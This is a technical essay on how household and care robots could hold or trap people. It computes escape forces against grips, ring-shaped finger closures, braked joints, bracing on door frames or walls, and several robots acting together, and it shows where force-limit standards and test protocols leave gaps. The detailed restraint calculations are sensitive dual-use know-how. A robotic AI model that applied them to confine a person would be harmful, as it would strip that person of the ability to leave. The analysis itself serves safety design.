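A person who falls without serious injury may still be unable to stand up again. Ambulance crews attend many older people who have fallen, and a high proportion do not need to go to hospital, but some of these people could not have got up alone. Doctors call a long wait on the ground a "long lie", and Relias Media's *Falls in the Elderly*, a guide for emergency physicians, lists it among the important consequences of falls, alongside serious injury and death. According to the National Academies, the American scientific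 advisory body, some studies link falls in frail older people, especially falls followed by a long lie, with higher mortality regardless of injury severity, although the finding is uncertain.

A standing person can use their weight, which presses their shoes to the floor and lets them lean, but a person lying on the floor has to lift it to get up. Suppose a 60 kg woman lies face down and tries to push herself up with her back straight, pivoting on her toes. Her centre of mass is 0.8 m from her toes and her hands are 1.2 m from them, so her hands must carry 589 × 0.8 / 1.2 = 393 N, or about 196 N each. The average woman in the surveys pushed upward with 135 N. A robot hand pressing with 100 N between her shoulder blades, 1.1 m from her toes, would add 92 N to the load on her arms.

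Most people avoid such a lift. They roll onto one side, draw up their knees and pull themselves up on a chair. This takes less force but requires some balance, joints that bend far enough and furniture within reach. An older man who can only just manage it has very little strength to spare, so a light touch on the shoulder, far below any contact limit, could keep him down.

The promise that a person could overpower the robot does not help someone who cannot get up from the floor alone. If the robot knocked him over by accident and then stepped back, he would stay there unless the robot or someone else helped him up.

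### Reference values for human strength

The table below gives the forces a person can exert for a few seconds, before fatigue reduces them. "Weak" is the 5th percentile for women, calculated as their average minus 1.645 standard deviations, and "strong" is the 95th percentile for men, calculated as their average plus 1.645 standard deviations. The unbraced and seated values come from Das and Wang, and all others come from the Aerospace Medical Research Laboratory report. Where two surveys in that report measured the same action, the table uses the one with the lower average for women.

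In most rows the weak value is about half the average for women, so under the assumption above it also roughly matches the strength of an average woman over 75. Frail people and small children are weaker than this.

| Action | Weak | Average woman | Average man | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-handed push, feet braced | 118 N | 234 N | 624 N | 867 N |
| Two-handed push, wall behind | 247 N | 550 N | 1,284 N | 1,941 N |
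| Sideways push with shoulder, feet braced | 199 N | 381 N | 854 N | 1,146 N |
| One-handed push, wall behind | 123 N | 245 N | 521 N | 757 N |
| One-handed push, standing unbraced, arm straight | 23 N | 48 N | 78 N | 132 N |
| One-arm pull, standing unbraced, elbow bent | 27 N | 66 N | 108 N | 129 N |
| One-arm pull, seated, elbow bent | 20 N | 107 N | 199 N | 281 N |
| Horizontal pull, probably with support | 197 N | 245 N | 403 N | 485 N |
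| Upward push with the arms | 103 N | 135 N | 232 N | 299 N |
| Straightening one leg against a firm support | 763 N | 1,252 N | 1,985 N | 2,788 N |
| Twisting the forearm, palm-down | 3.1 N·m | 6.5 N·m | 13.9 N·m | 19.2 N·m |

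## What holds a person in place: joints, grip and footing

When a robot holds a woman by the wrist, her pull passes through its fingers and arm, down to its feet and into the floor. She can move as soon as any part of that chain fails. The fingers may slip, a joint may turn, or the whole robot may slide or tip over. For a steady pull, the escape force is the smallest of three values:

*F*<sub>escape</sub> = min(*F*<sub>joint</sub>, *F*<sub>grip</sub>, *F*<sub>footing</sub>)

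A joint gives way at a force *F*<sub>joint</sub> = *τ*/*r*, where *τ* is the torque the joint can resist and *r* is the lever arm, the shortest distance from the joint to the line along which the person pulls. Suppose the robot's elbow can resist 30 newton-metres. If she pulls at right angles to the forearm, 30 cm from the elbow, the joint gives way at 100 N. If she pulls almost straight along the forearm, on a line that passes 5 cm from the elbow, the joint holds up to 600 N. An arm that can lift very little may therefore hold well against a pull along the forearm.

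*F*<sub>grip</sub> is the force at which the fingers slip. It equals *μ*<sub>g</sub>*N*, where *N* is the total squeezing force of the fingers and palm on her wrist and *μ*<sub>g</sub> is the friction coefficient between the robot's skin and hers. With a squeeze of 120 N and an assumed coefficient of 0.5, she slips out when she pulls with 60 N. This applies only if her wrist can slide. If the fingers close into a ring too narrow for her hand to pass through, she has to force them open, and the force she needs depends mainly on the torque of the finger joints.

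*F*<sub>footing</sub> is the force at which the robot itself slides or tips, whichever is lower. A robot of weight *W* slides at *μ*<sub>f</sub>*W*, where *μ*<sub>f</sub> is the friction coefficient of the floor. It tips at *Ws*/2*h*, where *s* is the depth of its stance from front to back and *h* is the height of the pull.

Of these failures, only a slipping grip always frees her. If a joint gives way, the arm stretches to the end of its travel, and then her pull loads the grip and footing again. If the robot slides, she drags it along by her wrist, and if it tips, it falls towards her. The formula gives the force at which she can move again, which may be less than the force needed to free her.

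### Two meanings of "force-limited"

The loose grip on the man's wrist pressed on him only when he pulled. A contact limit can therefore be read in two ways, and a robot built to one reading would differ from a robot built to the other.

A robot that *gives way* at its limit moves back whenever the force on the person reaches that limit, such as the 160 N permitted on a forearm. The escape force against such a robot can never be higher than the limit.

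A robot that *locks* never presses on anyone with more than 160 N, but its joints don't move when someone pushes against it. If we assume a brake holds a joint against 150 newton-metres, a person pushing 30 cm from that joint needs 500 N to turn it, about three times the force the robot may apply.

Friction puts many real joints somewhere between the two. Friction in the gears uses up part of the motor's torque when the motor pushes outward, and a person pushing the joint back has to overcome both the motor and the friction. With a motor torque *τ*<sub>m</sub>, measured after gearing, and a friction torque *τ*<sub>f</sub>, the joint pushes with *τ*<sub>m</sub> − *τ*<sub>f</sub> but resists with *τ*<sub>m</sub> + *τ*<sub>f</sub>. If the motor torque is 60 newton-metres and the friction torque is 12, then 30 cm from the joint the arm presses with 160 N and resists with 240 N. An engineer who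 measured only the pressing force would conclude that the arm exactly meets the forearm limit, and would miss the extra 80 N a person has to overcome to push it back.

A torque sensor on the outer side of the gears can correct this, because it measures the person's pull directly. The controller can then move the joint out of the way if it is programmed to do so.

### Gears and tendons

Most robot joints combine a small, fast motor with gears that reduce its speed and increase its torque. A person who turns the joint from outside has to spin the motor through those gears. A gear ratio of *n* multiplies the motor's friction by *n* and its inertia by *n*². If a motor has 0.02 newton-metres of friction, the person has to overcome 0.2 newton-metres with a 10:1 gear and 2 with a 100:1 gear, plus the friction of the gears themselves. The motor's inertia is multiplied by 100 with the first gear and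 10,000 with the second, which makes a highly geared joint especially hard to move with a sudden jerk. *Quasi-Direct Drive Actuation for a Lightweight Hip Exoskeleton with High Backdrivability* (2020) derives the same trend for a motorised frame worn at the hips, which resists its wearer less when the gear ratio is smaller.

Engineers measure this resistance by turning a joint from outside. *BiPathCPG* (2026) tested two planetary gearboxes by raising the torque on the output shaft from 0 to 1 newton-metre over 25 seconds and recording when the shaft began to turn steadily. *MIDAS Hand* (2026) tested the finger joints of three robot hands by switching off the motors and pushing on one joint at a time with a force gauge. The table adds a harmonic drive, a compact gear common in robot arms, from *Dynamic Multimodal Locomotion* (2023), and a leg actuator from *Cycloidal Quasi-Direct Drive Actuator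 Designs with Learning-based Torque Estimation for Legged Robotics* (2024). The last column converts each torque into a force, assuming a person pushes 5 cm from a finger joint or 30 cm from any other joint.

| Joint or gearbox | Torque that starts it turning | Force on the assumed lever arm |
|---|---|---|
| Finger joints, MIDAS | about 0.02 N·m | 0.4 N |
| Finger joints, Sharpa Wave | 0.03–0.62 N·m | 0.6–12 N |
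| Finger joints, Wuji Hand | did not turn | none measured |
| Two compound planetary gearboxes | 0.52 and 0.59 N·m | 1.7 and 2.0 N |
| Harmonic drive, 30:1 | 1.3 N·m | 4.3 N |
| Cycloidal leg actuator, 10:1 | 1.99 N·m | 6.6 N |

The 10:1 actuator takes more torque to turn than the 30:1 harmonic drive, so the gear ratio is clearly not the only influence. Once the cycloidal actuator is moving, 1.36 newton-metres are enough to keep it turning. Harmonic drives, cycloidal gears and belts all tend to stick and then slip, according to *Cable-Driven Actuation for Highly Dynamic Robotic Systems* (2018). A person who pushes against such a joint may therefore feel no movement at first and then feel it give way.

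With the power off, every joint in the table except the Wuji Hand's would give way to a toddler. The cycloidal actuator, for example, yields to 6.6 N. When powered, it can produce 89.9 newton-metres at its peak and 37.5 continuously. If its controller commands it to hold still, it can resist about 300 N at 30 cm for a short time, about 45 times as much as when it is off, and 125 N for longer.

The Wuji Hand has the opposite problem. Its joints cannot be turned by an outside force, so they keep their position without power. Fingers of this kind that had closed around a wrist would stay closed if the battery ran out. A robot with yielding arms could still hold a person firmly with its hands.

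In a tendon drive, like the one in 1X's NEO, a cable connects the motor to the joint. When someone pushes the joint, the cable carries the force back to the motor, so the joint gives way easily only if the motor's gear ratio is low and the cable has little friction. If the 95 percent backdrivability that 1X claims is the share of an outside torque that reaches the motor, friction in NEO's joints adds very little to the motor's own torque.

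### Brakes that lock when the power fails

Many industrial arms have a brake in each joint. A spring presses the brake shut, and electric current holds it open, so the arm locks when the power fails instead of dropping its load. This protects a worker standing under the arm, but it can keep a worker's hand pinned if the hand is already between the arm and a table.

To move a Universal Robots arm without drive power, the user has to push or pull it hard enough to make a friction clutch in the joint's brake slip, according to the company's manual page *Movement Without Drive Power*. The company calls this forced back-driving, reserves it for emergencies and servicing, and warns that the brake is not designed for manual release. Rainbow Robotics' *User Safety* gives similar instructions for that company's arms and adds that excessive force may overload the drive.

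The clutch is useful because it lets a locked joint give way, although only at a high force. A trapped person probably could not reach that force, because they may have only one hand free, with the other pinned by the arm in a position where they cannot lean. A colleague standing on the far side of the arm could reach it much more easily.

Cutting the power therefore does not reliably end a hold. On some arms an emergency stop also sets the brakes, so a bystander who presses the red button may lock the arm around the trapped person. Design rules determine whether a brake must have a release that a trapped person can reach.

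### What the robot does after it detects a contact

A robot with working sensors reacts to an unexpected contact within a fraction of a second. *IROS2022 collision experiment data*, the documentation for a set of impact tests, lists several reflexes that researchers have compared. The robot can retract from the contact or go limp, which engineers call zero-gravity mode because the motors support only the arm's own weight. It can also stop and hold, by making the position where it detected the contact its new target.

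If the arm retracts after contact, the gap opens and the person is free at once. If the arm goes limp, it stays where it is, but the person has only joint friction to push against, which is a few newtons in most of the cases above. If the arm stops and holds its position, the gap stays as narrow as it was at contact, and the controller resists any attempt to widen it. With a controller stiffness of 2 N per millimetre, a person has to push with 60 N to gain 3 cm.

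A stopped robot arm can trap someone with very little force. If the arm comes down across a cook's forearm on a kitchen counter and stops when it registers 30 N, it presses with less than a fifth of the force the standard permits. The gap under the arm is as high as his forearm but lower than his fist, so he cannot pull his hand back through it. He has to lift the arm, slide out sideways if there is room, or wait.

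Two commercial arms behaved differently after striking a simulated hand that could not recoil. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) took 934 measurements as they drove a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa down at 0.2 to 0.4 m/s onto a device that imitates the back of a hand, which they had fixed to a table. The UR10e never clamped the device, because its controller made the arm bounce back after the initial impact. The KUKA arm instead oscillated for a prolonged period, with the motion gradually fading.

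Factories that want faster robots also have a reason to buy arms that retract after contact. Svarny and colleagues reasoned that the UR10e's contact was brief enough for the transient limit of 280 N on the hand, instead of the 140 N limit for lasting contact. At one point in the robot's workspace, that would raise the permitted speed from 0.16 to 0.36 m/s. According to Kirschner and colleagues, almost all collaborative robots now have a built-in collision response, which is usually to back away.

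This does not mean that a household robot will release anyone it traps. Svarny and colleagues did not expect their results to carry over to other robots, or even to other positions of the same arms. In their tests, the arm struck from above with a blunt surface and was not gripping anything. If a robot already has its fingers around a person's wrist, it has to react by opening its hand, because retracting the arm pulls the person along and letting the arm go limp leaves the fingers closed around the wrist.

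The robot also has to recognise that it is trapping someone. This is hard for parallel robots, in which several jointed arms carry one platform and a hand can get caught between the links of an arm. *SafePR* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts whether such a robot has bumped into a person or clamped them. After a bump the robot retracts, and after clamping it opens the arm that has closed on the person. In earlier experiments, *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) compared going limp, retracting, opening the links, and the last two together. Retracting while opening the links took longer to remove the contact than retracting alone.

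When a care robot helps a man out of his armchair, it has to hold his forearm, and a reflex that let go at the first few newtons would drop him. Its designers therefore have to raise the threshold or switch the reflex off during the lift. If he then changes his mind and pulls back, the robot may register his resistance as part of his weight.

### Why stopping counts as safe

Engineers have long treated a motionless robot as harmless, and some recent safety software still builds on that idea. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that supervises a robot arm controlled by AI. In every control cycle, the program checks a short stretch of planned movement followed by a braking manoeuvre. If it can verify that both are safe, the arm carries out the planned stretch. Otherwise, the arm brakes.

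The earlier work behind the 2024 version defines a fully stopped robot as safe indefinitely. That made sense because the robot had to stop before anyone could touch it. The 2024 version permits contact and limits the impact energy according to whether the person could be clamped. Developers can add a separate reaction scheme to reduce lasting clamping forces. Without one, the arm could hit a hand gently enough to pass the check, brake, and stay on top of the hand.

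Test procedures have the same gap. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021) is a protocol for factory arms that might crush a body part against something solid. It uses the same kind of measurement as DGUV's test. If an arm settled at 130 N on the measuring device set up for a hand and stayed there until someone switched it off, it would meet the force criterion. The protocol has no step in which the tester tries to pull the device out.

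### How well the robot stands

Unlike a factory arm, a household humanoid is not bolted to the floor, so a person it is holding may be able to drag it. A robot with NEO's mass of 30 kg weighs 294 N. On a floor with an assumed friction coefficient of 0.5, a horizontal pull of about 147 N makes it slide, however strong its joints are. On a polished floor with a coefficient of 0.2, about 59 N is enough. A robot with Figure 03's mass of 61 kg would slide at about 299 N on a floor with a coefficient of 0.5.

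Tipping usually comes sooner. The table applies the two footing formulas to the 30 kg robot, assuming it stands rigidly with its centre of mass over the middle of its stance.

| Stance and height of the pull | Slides at | Tips at |
|---|---|---|
| Feet side by side (25 cm deep), pull at 1 m | 147 N | 37 N |
| One foot forward (60 cm deep), pull at 1 m | 147 N | 88 N |
| One foot forward (60 cm deep), pull at 0.5 m | 147 N | 177 N |

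A humanoid can lean away from a pull and step, as a person does in a tug-of-war, which makes it harder to topple at chest height than a robot that stands still. In *Thor*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to do this on a 35 kg Unitree G1. They calculated that, to balance a horizontal pull *F* on its hands at height *h*, the robot must shift its centre of mass by *Fh*/*W*, where *W* is its weight. The same balance limits how hard a standing man can pull on a handle. During training, they rewarded the controller for keeping the shift close to this value.

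In the tests, the G1 pulled on a horizontal rope at hand height, 20 times under each condition. Using both hands and stepping backward, it reached an average peak of 167.7 N, nearly half its weight. With one hand, it reached 147.5 N. The rope pulled back on the robot with equal force, so its footing withstood the same loads. The floor must have had a friction coefficient of at least 0.49, or the robot would have slipped.

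The one-handed figure is between the 108 N that young men managed when pulling with their feet side by side and the 160 N that the standard permits on a forearm. A G1 with a secure grip could therefore pull such a man off balance without exceeding the limit, unless he moved a foot to brace himself. Unitree's rating of about 2 kg per arm doesn't reflect this because it describes lifting.

The robot was much weaker when it could not step. Standing in place, it pulled straight back with about 60 N and diagonally backward with 127 N. Li and colleagues also had it tow a 1.7-ton car with two adults inside, but the car was in neutral and rolled with a pull of only around 160 N.

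When the G1 leaned to resist high loads, its centre of mass lay beyond the edge of its feet, so only the pull on its hands kept it from falling over. If a person who has been pulling hard suddenly steps towards the robot, that support disappears, and the robot has to catch itself within a step or two. A person can also weaken the robot's footing by lifting. An upward pull of 100 N on the arm of the 30 kg robot takes that much weight off its feet and lowers the force needed to slide it from 147 to 97 N. The man who tries to sit back down in his armchair has the opposite effect. If he hangs 200 N of his weight on the robot's hand, the robot will not slide until he also pulls sideways with 247 N, though it may well tip.

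*FALCON* (2025), which describes an earlier humanoid controller, also reports tests in which people pulled on a G1 and a Booster T1 while the robots stood still. It attributes one robot's better result to a lower centre of mass. The motors, especially those in the wrists, overheated quickly under sustained load but tolerated short bursts.

The person also needs footing to drag the robot. The 60 kg woman in socks slips on a polished floor at 118 N. If the 30 kg robot's rubber feet can resist 147 N on the same floor, she will slide towards the robot when she pulls, instead of dragging it away.

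### Bracing

All of these limits assume that only the floor holds the robot in place. Suppose the woman has got out of the front door and the robot, still inside, has her by the wrist, with its free forearm braced across the inside of the door frame. When she pulls, the forearm presses against the frame and the frame pushes back. *F*<sub>footing</sub> rises from 147 N to whatever the frame and the bracing arm can bear, and the escape force then depends on the joints and the grip. The frame helps only against a pull out of the house, so if she steps back inside, the robot has to rely on its weight and the friction of the floor again.

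A fixed rail braces the robot in more directions. If the robot holds a banister with its other hand, and that arm can withstand 200 N, its footing and arm together can resist up to 147 + 200 = 347 N before the robot moves. A high enough rail can also stop the robot from tipping. The contact limits apply only to contact with people, so the robot may grip the banister as hard as its motors allow, even if it may squeeze a wrist only gently.

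How much the brace adds depends on the robot's type of force limit. If the robot gives way when the force on her wrist reaches 160 N, she needs at most 160 N to get free, with or without the door frame. The brace still matters, because the same robot would tip over at 37 N in the middle of a room, and few people can pull with 160 N unless they brace themselves too. If the robot locks, its design does not cap the force she may need. She could need several hundred newtons if its fingers form a closed ring around her wrist and cannot be turned from outside, its arm is braked, and the door frame is solid.

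Controllers may not yet use this. *FALCON* lists leaning and bracing as situations its method does not cover, because it models forces only on the hands. But a robot can also become braced by accident. If a man drags a 30 kg robot across the living room by its arm, its shoulders may catch on the door frame, and the pull that moved it easily over the carpet may no longer move it.

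## Holding limbs and adding up permitted contacts

The simplest hold is a squeeze on one wrist. Suppose a robot presses two flat, padded fingers against opposite sides of a woman's wrist, each with the 160 N that the standard permits on a forearm. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, each finger resists sliding with up to 80 N, so she slips out if she pulls straight back with more than 160 N, which equals the contact limit only because of the assumed coefficient.

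The permitted squeeze may be slightly weaker if the limit covers the combined force of pressing and dragging. Just before she slips, each finger presses on her skin with 160 N and drags along it with 80 N, which combine to 179 N. Under that limit, the robot may press with only 143 N on each side, and she needs 143 N to pull free.

The table compares three assumed friction coefficients with the strength values for a weak woman, an average woman, an average man and a strong man. The first row might approximate soapy skin, and the last might approximate rubber fingertips on dry skin.

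| Friction coefficient | Pull needed | Free when standing unbraced | Free when seated | Free with support for the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 N | All but the weak woman | All but the weak woman | All four |
| 0.5 | 160 N | Nobody | Average and strong man | All four |
| 0.8 | 256 N | Nobody | Strong man | Average and strong man |

Her best option is to twist her wrist while pulling. Friction resists sliding with the same total force in every direction, so if her wrist has a radius of 3 cm, turning it inside the grip takes a torque of 160 × 0.03 = 4.8 newton-metres. The average woman in the surveys managed 6.5. Once her skin is sliding around the robot's fingers, little friction remains to resist a pull along her arm, and she can work her wrist out. The weak woman's 3.1 newton-metres are not enough. Twisting also fails if the robot's own wrist turns with hers.

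Her free hand may help more. If four robot fingers on one side share the 160 N, each presses with 40 N, and she can bend them back one at a time. Poor footing hardly matters, because her held wrist pushes against the robot's palm while she pries. But if the finger joints don't turn when pushed from outside, prying doesn't work either.

She can also jerk backwards. A 60 kg woman moving at half a metre per second has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, enough to drag her wrist 4.7 cm through a grip that resists with 160 N, provided the robot's arm does not follow. Two or three jerks might free her wrist, but the wider part of her hand would still have to pass between the robot's fingers.

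### Fingers closed around the wrist

A robot hand that closes into a ring around a person's wrist can hold it with almost no squeezing force. If a man's wrist measures 16 cm around and his hand measures 21 cm with the thumb tucked in, a ring of robot fingers measuring 18 cm around leaves a gap of about 3 mm on all sides of the wrist, but his hand cannot pass through it.

When he pulls, his hand wedges into the ring. If the hand widens like a cone whose sides slope at 20 degrees to the arm, the coefficient of friction is again 0.5, and the load spreads evenly around the ring, a pull of 100 N pushes the two halves apart with only about 30 N. Fingers that can stay shut against 160 N would therefore resist a pull of roughly 530 N, more than three times what they resisted as flat pads. A real hand is softer and less regular than a cone, so the figure is rough, but a ring clearly lets weak fingers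 resist a much stronger pull.

Soft materials can also form such a grip. *Flexible Morphing Aerial Robot with Inflatable Structure for Perching-based Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a flying robot that grips a person's arm with inflated joints. It held on while the arm swung with accelerations of up to 14.7 m/s², about one and a half times gravity. The joints keep their pressure when the pump and valves are switched off. The robot moved with the arm, so it did not restrain the person. A heavier robot with the same kind of grip might restrain someone, and switching it off would not open the grip.

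### Whether the person's own pull counts

The load from a ring falls mainly on the base of the hand, where the standard permits 140 N. None of the four people in the strength table can pull that hard with one arm while standing unbraced. The strong man pulls hardest, at 129 N. The ring can therefore hold any of them without exceeding the limit, even if the robot would give way at 140 N.

Whose force the limit covers matters only for stronger pulls, such as the average man's 199 N when seated.

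A robot that never moves can restrain a person as a handcuff does, without exerting force on a limb that keeps still. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that such a robot has not pressed on anyone, but the same argument would apply to the handcuff. Counting every force, however, would lead to odd results. A man who leans on a robot's forearm with 300 N to get out of a chair has chosen to exceed the limit, and a robot that gave way at 140 N would let him fall.

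In both cases the man can end the force by relaxing. The man leaning on the forearm can then walk away, but the man in the ring is still stuck. A sensible rule would therefore count a person's own pull whenever pulling is the only way to leave.

Product information tends to focus on how hard a gripper squeezes. Robotiq, which makes grippers for robot arms, presents its Hand-E gripper as suitable for work near people because users can reduce its maximum force from 185 N to the 140 N permitted on fingers. The company also lists a self-locking mechanism that prevents drops, even when the robot stops unexpectedly. The 140 N setting limits how hard the gripper closes, but forcing a self-locking gripper open could take far more force.

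### Robots that handle human limbs

Researchers are building robots that hold people by the arm to rescue, bathe or dress them. Their work shows how well robots can now grip an arm, but they have mostly tested it on cooperative people, simulated people or mannequins.

In *Proprioceptive Estimation of Forces Using Underactuated Fingers for Robot-Initiated pHRI*, Ballesteros, Pastor and colleagues (2020) closed a two-fingered gripper around the forearms of five volunteers, who then pulled in different directions. Each finger resists more strongly the further the person forces it open, until the motor reaches a torque cap. Six force sensors on the gripper's mount recorded the pulls, and the researchers used these recordings to train a program to estimate the force from the gripper's own motor and joint readings. They wanted a robot to be able to detect what the person wants and comply. Sideways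 pulls were clear in the motor readings, but vertical pulls were harder to detect because the fingers tended to slip. The researchers had trained the volunteers to limit their force, so the experiment could not establish how hard someone must pull to break free.

A robot may also need to identify which part of the arm it is holding. For *Dataset with Tactile and Kinesthetic Information from a Human Forearm* (2022), Pastor, Lin-Yang and colleagues squeezed one person's forearm 780 times, at 13 places between wrist and elbow. In each trial the motors went from 10 to 90 percent of their maximum torque and back. A neural network estimated the location from the pressure pattern and the finger angles. The team wanted to make handling safer, but the same information would help a robot restrain someone. A ring closed near the elbow loosens as it slides toward the narrower wrist, and a robot that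 can locate its grip could tighten its fingers to match.

Some care tasks involve restraint by design, at least briefly. *Manip4Care* (Koh and Qureshi, 2025) describes a bathing system in which one robot arm moves a person's limb into position and holds it while a second arm washes it. The planning software models the grip as rigid and free of slip. If it cannot find a next position within the range of the person's joints, the robot pauses. The pause protects the shoulder from overextension but does not open the gripper. Koh and Qureshi tested the system in simulation and on a mannequin, so their tests do not show how a person would react to being held during a long pause.

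Rescue research likewise treats slipping as a failure. *A High-Fidelity Simulation Framework for Grasping Stability Analysis in Human Casualty Manipulation* (2024) simulates a robot hand gripping a casualty's arm and pulling along it, to study whether the grasp stays stable. A grip that doesn't slip on an unconscious casualty would also be harder for a conscious person to escape.

In *Finding Biomechanically Safe Trajectories for Robot Manipulation of the Human Body* (2023), a Franka arm repositioned a real person's limb, and the forces calculated from the robot's joint torques were very small. The paper suggests this was because the person's own muscles helped support the limb. The readings would be quite different if the person resisted, so low forces during cooperative care reveal little about how strong the hold is.

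### Adding up the contacts

A robot may touch several parts of the body at once. When a man lies face up, the standard permits 140 N on his chest, 180 N on his pelvis, 150 N on each upper arm and 220 N on each thigh. The total is

140 + 180 + 2 × 150 + 2 × 220 = 1,060 N,

or the weight of about 108 kg. Every one of the six contacts complies with the table.

He can move one limb at a time, so he does not have to push with 1,060 N to start moving. Suppose a contact presses on his upper arm with 150 N, 30 cm from the shoulder. Lifting the arm takes 45 newton-metres, slightly more than the 40 assumed earlier for a man's shoulder, so he cannot lift it. If the contact is 20 cm from the shoulder, he needs 30 newton-metres and can lift it.

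Several contacts at once restrain a person more than the sum of their separate effects. If the robot holds only an arm, the person can roll over, draw up their knees or push themselves along the floor to get better leverage. If it also presses on the chest, pelvis and thighs, those movements become difficult, and the person has to free each limb mostly with that limb's own muscles.

A light robot cannot produce 1,060 N as a net push. Unitree's 35 kg G1 weighs about 343 N, and it cannot press down on someone with more than its weight unless it pulls on something fixed. Its sideways force is even lower because its feet slide at about 172 N on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5. That is close to the 168 N it reached when pulling on a rope.

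Squeezing avoids this limit. If a robot presses a woman's upper arms against her sides with 150 N each, the two forces cancel and put no net push on the robot's feet. A 35 kg robot can do this as well as a 100 kg one, provided its arms are strong enough. Applying 150 N at 40 cm from the robot's shoulder takes 60 newton-metres of torque. Judging by their arm payloads, neither the G1 nor NEO would reach 150 N, though payload may understate how hard they can squeeze close to the chest.

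The forces on the two sides of a squeeze also have to balance. If a robot presses on someone's chest and back at once, the chest limit of 140 N caps both forces, even though the standard permits 210 N on the back. Any extra force on the back would push the person forwards, and the robot's feet would have to resist it.

### Pressing against a wall

A wall can supply the second side of the squeeze. If the G1 pushes a woman's chest against a wall with 140 N, the wall pushes back on her with the same force. The robot needs only 140 N of friction at its feet, which is less than the 172 N at which they slide.

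However, the wall also lets her push harder. Even the weak woman in the strength table can push with 247 N using both hands, enough to slide the robot backwards. With one hand she manages 123 N and can't move it, but the average woman can, with 245 N. A pinned woman can also try to slide out sideways, which takes 140 N if the coefficient of friction is 0.5 at both her chest and her back.

The robot would restrain a person more effectively by holding their arms. If a man's arms are outstretched, a shoulder torque of 40 newton-metres produces only 67 N at each wrist, or 134 N in total, so the G1 could pin both his wrists to the wall without slipping or coming near the 160 N limit. To get free, he would have to bend his elbows for leverage, or raise a foot and kick the robot away. Because the wall supports his hips, his leg can push with far more than 172 N.

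In a narrow corridor, the robot might brace its back against the opposite wall. It would then no longer depend on friction at its feet and would be much harder to kick away. *Brace Yourself* (2026) examines bracing against the environment as a way for humanoids to manipulate objects with more force.

The contact limits could still help the person in the corridor if the robot has to give way to any force above its limit. She could then make it yield by pressing one palm against it with 140 N. The average woman can do this with a wall behind her, but the weak woman falls 17 N short.

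### A second robot

A person held by one wrist can use the other hand to pry the robot's fingers open. A robot that grips both wrists prevents this, but its one pair of feet must resist the combined pull on both of its hands. Two robots that each hold one wrist also prevent it, and they have two pairs of feet to resist the pull.

A pull of about 343 N would slide two 35 kg robots together across the floor. A 60 kg woman in rubber-soled shoes would lose her footing at 353 N, so she could barely drag them even with unlimited muscle strength. A third robot holding her around the waist would raise the pull needed to 515 N, and she would slip before the group moved. Her maximum pull of 353 N, if shared equally, would put only about 118 N on each robot, and no contact would exceed the table's values.

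The promise that a person can overpower a household robot is about one person and one robot. A home with several robots, or a care home with a dozen, would also need a limit on what the robots may do together.

### Robots that hug

Hugging robots are useful evidence because they are built to close their arms around people. In *The Six Hug Commandments*, Block, Christen and colleagues (2021) tested HuggieBot 2.0, which has two padded arms, a heated and inflated torso, and a steel frame. They replaced the grippers with mittens. As the arms close, each joint stops separately when its torque reaches a threshold of 10 newton-metres at the shoulder or 5 at the elbow. Assuming the contact is 50 cm from the shoulder and 25 cm from the elbow, either threshold corresponds to a force of about 20 N.

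That is a gentle squeeze, but the powered joints are "not easily backdrivable". The frame also has a wide base and a counterweight so that a large user cannot tip it over. To get out, the user therefore relies mainly on the robot detecting that they want to be released.

A sensor in the back of the robot's inflated torso registers the pressure of the user's hands, and the robot lets go when that pressure drops. It also lets go when the user pushes against its arms and the torque at a shoulder or elbow exceeds 20 newton-metres. Reaching that torque takes a push of about 40 N at the shoulder or 80 N at the elbow, under the same assumptions about leverage. The average woman standing unbraced can push with 48 N using one hand, and leaning back adds her weight. A frail user might not reach 40 N and would depend on the pressure sensor.

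Block and colleagues had improved on an earlier version, HuggieBot 1.0, in which users had to press a sensor at a particular place on the robot's back to end the hug. Some people did not naturally put a hand there, and the sensor would be useless to someone whose arms the robot had trapped. The newer design principle calls for reliable release "regardless of his or her arm positions".

In the study, 32 people each exchanged eight hugs with the robot under different conditions, then an average of about 16 more. In half of the eight, the robot ignored the user's signals and let go one second after its arms closed. Seventeen participants said they preferred the hugs that ended when they wanted, and some complained that the timed hugs were "too short!" or that the robot "didn't want to hug me!" The ratings for the two kinds of release did not differ significantly, and people rated the robot as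 very safe throughout.

These were reactions to a robot that let go too early. People might respond quite differently to one that held on for ten seconds after they leaned back. The participants had also signed up to hug a robot and knew about its emergency stop, so their high safety ratings may not apply to someone who never wanted the hug.

As with a padded hand on a forearm, a hug reaches the force limit well before the pressure limit. *Soft is Safe* (2025), a review of soft robots, reports a study in which 28 children aged 4 to 10 hugged a pressure-sensing doll. The highest pressure was 2.623 pounds per square inch, or about 1.8 N/cm². The standard permits at least 120 N/cm² on the chest, more than sixty times as much. But a robot's forearm pressing at 1.8 N/cm² over 100 cm² would exert about 181 N, above the chest's force limit of 140 N.

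An adult can escape a hug within that limit by letting her legs fold. If a robot presses on her chest and back with 140 N each and the coefficient of friction against her clothes is 0.5, friction can support 140 N of her weight. A 60 kg woman weighs 589 N, so she slides down through the robot's arms unless they catch under her armpits. Once on the floor, she may still have to get past the robot. A 12 kg toddler weighs only 118 N, so the same hug would hold the child up.

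### Arms that yield on purpose

A more recent controller comes closer to the household robot that Musk described. In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a G1 to move each part of its arm as if a spring were pulling it towards the intended position. The pull increases with distance, up to a force limit that the user can set between 5 and 15 N. When someone pushes harder than this, the arm moves.

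Lu and colleagues first simulated a person trying to break out of a hug. With the yielding controller, the force at the robot's hand settled at around 10 N, compared with more than 20 N for an ordinary controller that only tracked the planned movement. At the elbow and shoulder, the force stayed near 7 to 10 N with the yielding controller and reached 15 to 20 N with the others.

They then pushed on the real robot's wrist with a force gauge. The ordinary controller resisted up to 24.59 N, and a controller trained to withstand strong forces resisted up to 51.14 N. In both cases the arm hardly gave way and the torso shifted instead, often unbalancing the robot. With the yielding controller, the arm moved at roughly the chosen force limit in every posture, although the force sometimes exceeded that limit by 1 to 3 N. The robot also hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure sensors, and the force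 stayed bounded even when the mannequin stood slightly out of place.

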